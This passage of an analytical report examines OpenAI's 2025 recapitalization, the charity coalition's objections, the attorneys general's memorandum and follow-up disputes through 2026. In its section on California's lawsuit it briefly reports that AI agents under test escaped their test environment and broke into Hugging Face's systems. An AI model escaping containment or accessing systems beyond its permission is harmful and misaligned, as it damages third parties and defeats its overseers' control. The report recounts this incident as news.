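In September Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI and then wrote to its board. According to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the directors that the restructuring was still subject to review. They also raised children's safety, citing news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides. These safety concerns gave the attorneys general a reason to scrutinize OpenAI that had little to do with the value of charitable assets.

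Public Citizen also kept up its opposition, urging both attorneys general in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company. The stake was slightly more than the minimum the coalition had named in April, but Public Citizen objected that OpenAI as a whole already operated as a for-profit. OpenAI's leaders worried that such lobbying might succeed, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Wilkins's *Structural Failure*.

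### The subpoenas

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal orders to provide evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the San Francisco Foundation, as part of its litigation with Musk. The foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) excerpts the article. The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation.

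The best-documented case is Encode's. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on the organization and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode had supported. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that a sheriff delivered the subpoena to Calvin's home.

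Ann O'Leary, who had signed OpenAI's May letter to Bonta, said the company's main goal with the subpoenas was to find out who funded the advocacy groups and whether those backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. She accused the groups of avoiding the question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. The subpoenaed groups in The Decoder's report denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

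It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about funding, since Musk was suing the company and running a competitor. But Encode's discussions with lawmakers about SB 53 would reveal little about who paid for its work. Some of OpenAI's suspicions were also flimsy. It suspected another group, CANI, of being connected to Musk, partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after what the street used to be called.

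Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, responded publicly that the foundation had criticized OpenAI because of the foundation's focus on philanthropy. She described OpenAI as "effectively one of the largest nonprofit entities in history", with assets built up for a charitable purpose. This explains why a community foundation would take an interest in the restructuring without any encouragement from Musk. The known overlap between the foundation and Musk seems to consist of similar legal arguments and the petition's use of Musk's bid, and these are poor evidence of coordination.

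It is unclear whether the foundation gave OpenAI any documents before Musk lost the case in May 2026.

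## Did the coalition get what it asked for?

The coalition got little of what it had asked for. On 27 October 2025, Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI, promising not to object to the restructuring if certain conditions were met. Jennings issued a similar statement for Delaware the next day, and OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete. The regulators called it a recapitalization because the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its rights in the business for shares in a new public benefit corporation.

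| Demand in the April petition | Result |
|---|---|
| A court order stopping the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with all concerns | No lawsuit. Bonta agreed not to object, after OpenAI had dropped its first plan |
| A full accounting of the nonprofit's assets | None made public |
| A valuation that counted control and came to at least $97.4 billion | A stake of about $130 billion, with no published valuation |
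| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | None |

The memorandum did favor the coalition on one legal question. The petitioners had argued at length that California could supervise a Delaware charity's assets, and OpenAI's lawyers had not conceded that a charitable trust existed. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit "holds charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California" (California Department of Justice, 2025). A recital also names the nonprofit as an example of the out-of-state charities that the Attorney General supervises.

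### Control of the company

The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the new company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or a material part of its assets, and in most cases to create new voting shares.

A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly answers Garrison Lovely's objection that a power to dismiss directors would not change their legal duties. On other subjects, such as lobbying, the directors still have to balance the mission against profit.

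In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Because the group focused on control, it had more to be pleased with than Blackwell's coalition did. But it considered the new arrangement a significant downgrade from the old one, in which the nonprofit had managed the business directly.

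It also found a weakness in the nonprofit's power over directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so a removal over its objection is unlikely for now. It would become easier if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

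Bonta also gained some powers the petition had not requested. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, and he can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. Not For Private Gain thought this might lead to more supervision in practice than the old structure had, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business.

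### Independence

When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The other directors must attend annual training on their duties to each board, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A charity that supervises an AI developer probably needs this help, but the support also makes the charity dependent on the company.

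Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that "there's a bazillion conflicts of interest here". She also worried that startups might copy the structure to avoid taxes. Orson Aguilar said the nonprofit was still influenced by the company it "supposedly oversees". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was less critical. He said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but that its effect would depend on who served on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

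### The value of the stake

The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent in the new company. The stake was worth $130 billion at the time, a third more than the petition's minimum.

The comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because OpenAI had become more valuable since April. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a value of $500 billion for the company, up from $300 billion. The petitioners' minimum was 32 percent of the earlier value, so the nonprofit received more dollars than they asked for but a smaller share. However, that minimum was partly payment for giving up control, and the nonprofit kept some control.

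The nonprofit also gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. It received a warrant that will entitle it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth about $5 trillion. The warrant would make up for some of what the nonprofit gave up if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or what the final profit caps were, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain also said the warrant might encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

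Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction, and one of her aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Neither her announcement nor the memorandum gives a valuation, and the memorandum does not mention the size of the stake. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

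Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed the nonprofit received fair value. Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, a coalition member. Their claim may go too far, since Moelis could have reached a view that Jennings did not publish. But the coalition had wanted a valuation the public could examine, and it didn't get one.

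### Why the assets stayed with the nonprofit

Bonta defended the terms in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to make sure OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stayed in California. Jennings said the commitments reinforced the "guardrails" on a powerful technology. Her department attributed OpenAI's change of plan in May to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

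OpenAI defended the deal mainly by pointing to the size of the nonprofit's stake. In a passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, the company wrote that the shares and the warrant would make the nonprofit "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success".

None of these statements explains why the assets could not have gone to an independent charity, as health insurers' assets did in the 1990s. Both attorneys general wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the business, which was a good reason to reject a complete separation in May 2025.

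That reason was weaker by October, because the recapitalization had separated control from ownership. The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N stock and holds its 26 percent stake in ordinary shares. As Aguilar and Bracy pointed out, it could dispose of the ordinary shares and still choose the board. The attorneys general could therefore have asked OpenAI to move some or all of the $130 billion to an independent charity with the same purpose, and left the Class N stock with the nonprofit. But the nonprofit would have lost the votes that help protect its directors from removal by other shareholders, and it might have had less money for its own oversight.

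The nonprofit will spend the money itself instead. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and technical work on "AI resilience", but did not say when it would pay out the funds. In September 2025, OpenAI had already announced a separate $50 million fund for nonprofits and community-minded organizations. That kind of grantmaking is closest to what the San Francisco Foundation does, but the fund amounts to less than 0.05% of the value of the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that the nonprofit had made progress toward its philanthropic goals, "if perhaps slowly", and valued its shares at close to $200 billion.

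In its first response, the coalition commended Bonta for listening and for showing commitment to enforcing directors' duties, according to the San Francisco Foundation, but said it still had concerns about independence and the valuation. Bell, who gave the foundation's statement to Politico, said the coalition had been "clear and consistent" in asking for an independent valuation and independent governance of the assets.

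### Attempts to reopen the agreement

In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the coalition wrote to Bonta because it wanted him to revisit the deal. It argued that trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they stood to gain. Aguilar said there was increasing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta.

The argument was well chosen because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. His office also reserved all its rights. But the memorandum does not say what should happen if OpenAI misled him, and a regulator would find it much harder to undo a completed restructuring than to block a proposed one.

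The requests had also become more modest. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked for an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, for the nonprofit to receive whatever it was owed "in light of its current structure", and for a review of whether the nonprofit's governance was working. The coalition still described its goal as putting the assets under an independent charity, but did not list that among its requests to Bonta.

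The week after Musk lost his case, the coalition wrote to Bonta again about OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chipmaker Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo were among Cerebras's investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and cited a California law on transactions in which a charity's directors have a personal interest. That law provides procedures for approving such transactions, so the investments alone would not prove wrongdoing. Bonta would have to find out who approved the contract and what they knew.

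In July the coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock offerings, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual structure. Aguilar and Bracy added that Bonta's office had confirmed "an ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in response to a public records request. They did not say what the investigation was about. It could concern the charitable assets, but an agency may also mention an open investigation simply to explain why it is withholding records.

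### Christiano's appointment and the report card

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. He became the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board and not the company's. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

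An online *OpenAI Report Card* marked the deal's first anniversary in October. The coalition almost certainly wrote it, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own and quotes a line from that letter that closely matches the coalition's announcement of its letter that month. The *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

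This seems a fair description of the board. OpenAI may even have fallen slightly short of the memorandum's wording, which called for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, because Christiano was new. But Delaware required only that there be two directors who serve solely on that board, and neither group of critics has raised the difference.

The report card is less reliable on safety. It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but the memorandum actually requires the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs. The report card also criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change of wording elsewhere would not necessarily breach the memorandum.

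There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain welcomed this testimony but found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of early September, the nonprofit had also not appointed a chief executive.

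### California's lawsuit

Bonta eventually sued OpenAI, though for different reasons from the coalition's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office began investigating the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November it sued in San Francisco, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

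The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. It relies on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, both of which the state could use against a business that had never been a charity. The opening paragraphs concern OpenAI's conduct. They do not mention the memorandum or address whether the nonprofit's directors performed their duties or what its assets are worth.

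*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information".

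If that is true, it also matters for the settlement, because Bonta accepted OpenAI's word that the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit, and his continued supervision depends on OpenAI keeping his office informed. The suit gives him a reason to check what OpenAI told him in 2025, though it does not show that any of that information was false.

### Anthropic's $50 million

Six days before the suit, the San Francisco Foundation announced its fund from Anthropic. The fund focuses on San Francisco. Its first four grants total $500,000 and support a food bank, free meals, a winter shelter and a toy program run by firefighters.

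"Anthropic is making a real commitment to the place it calls home," Blackwell said in the announcement, and he hoped others would do the same. The commitment equals nearly a quarter of what his foundation reported granting in one year.

In 2025, OpenAI suggested that competitors might be funding its critics. The Anthropic fund is poor evidence for that, because it came nineteen months after the petition and more than a year after the settlement. But it creates a potential conflict of interest, because the coalition is still asking regulators to scrutinize OpenAI's plans to go public, and one of the coalition's leading members now manages a large fund for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and investors.
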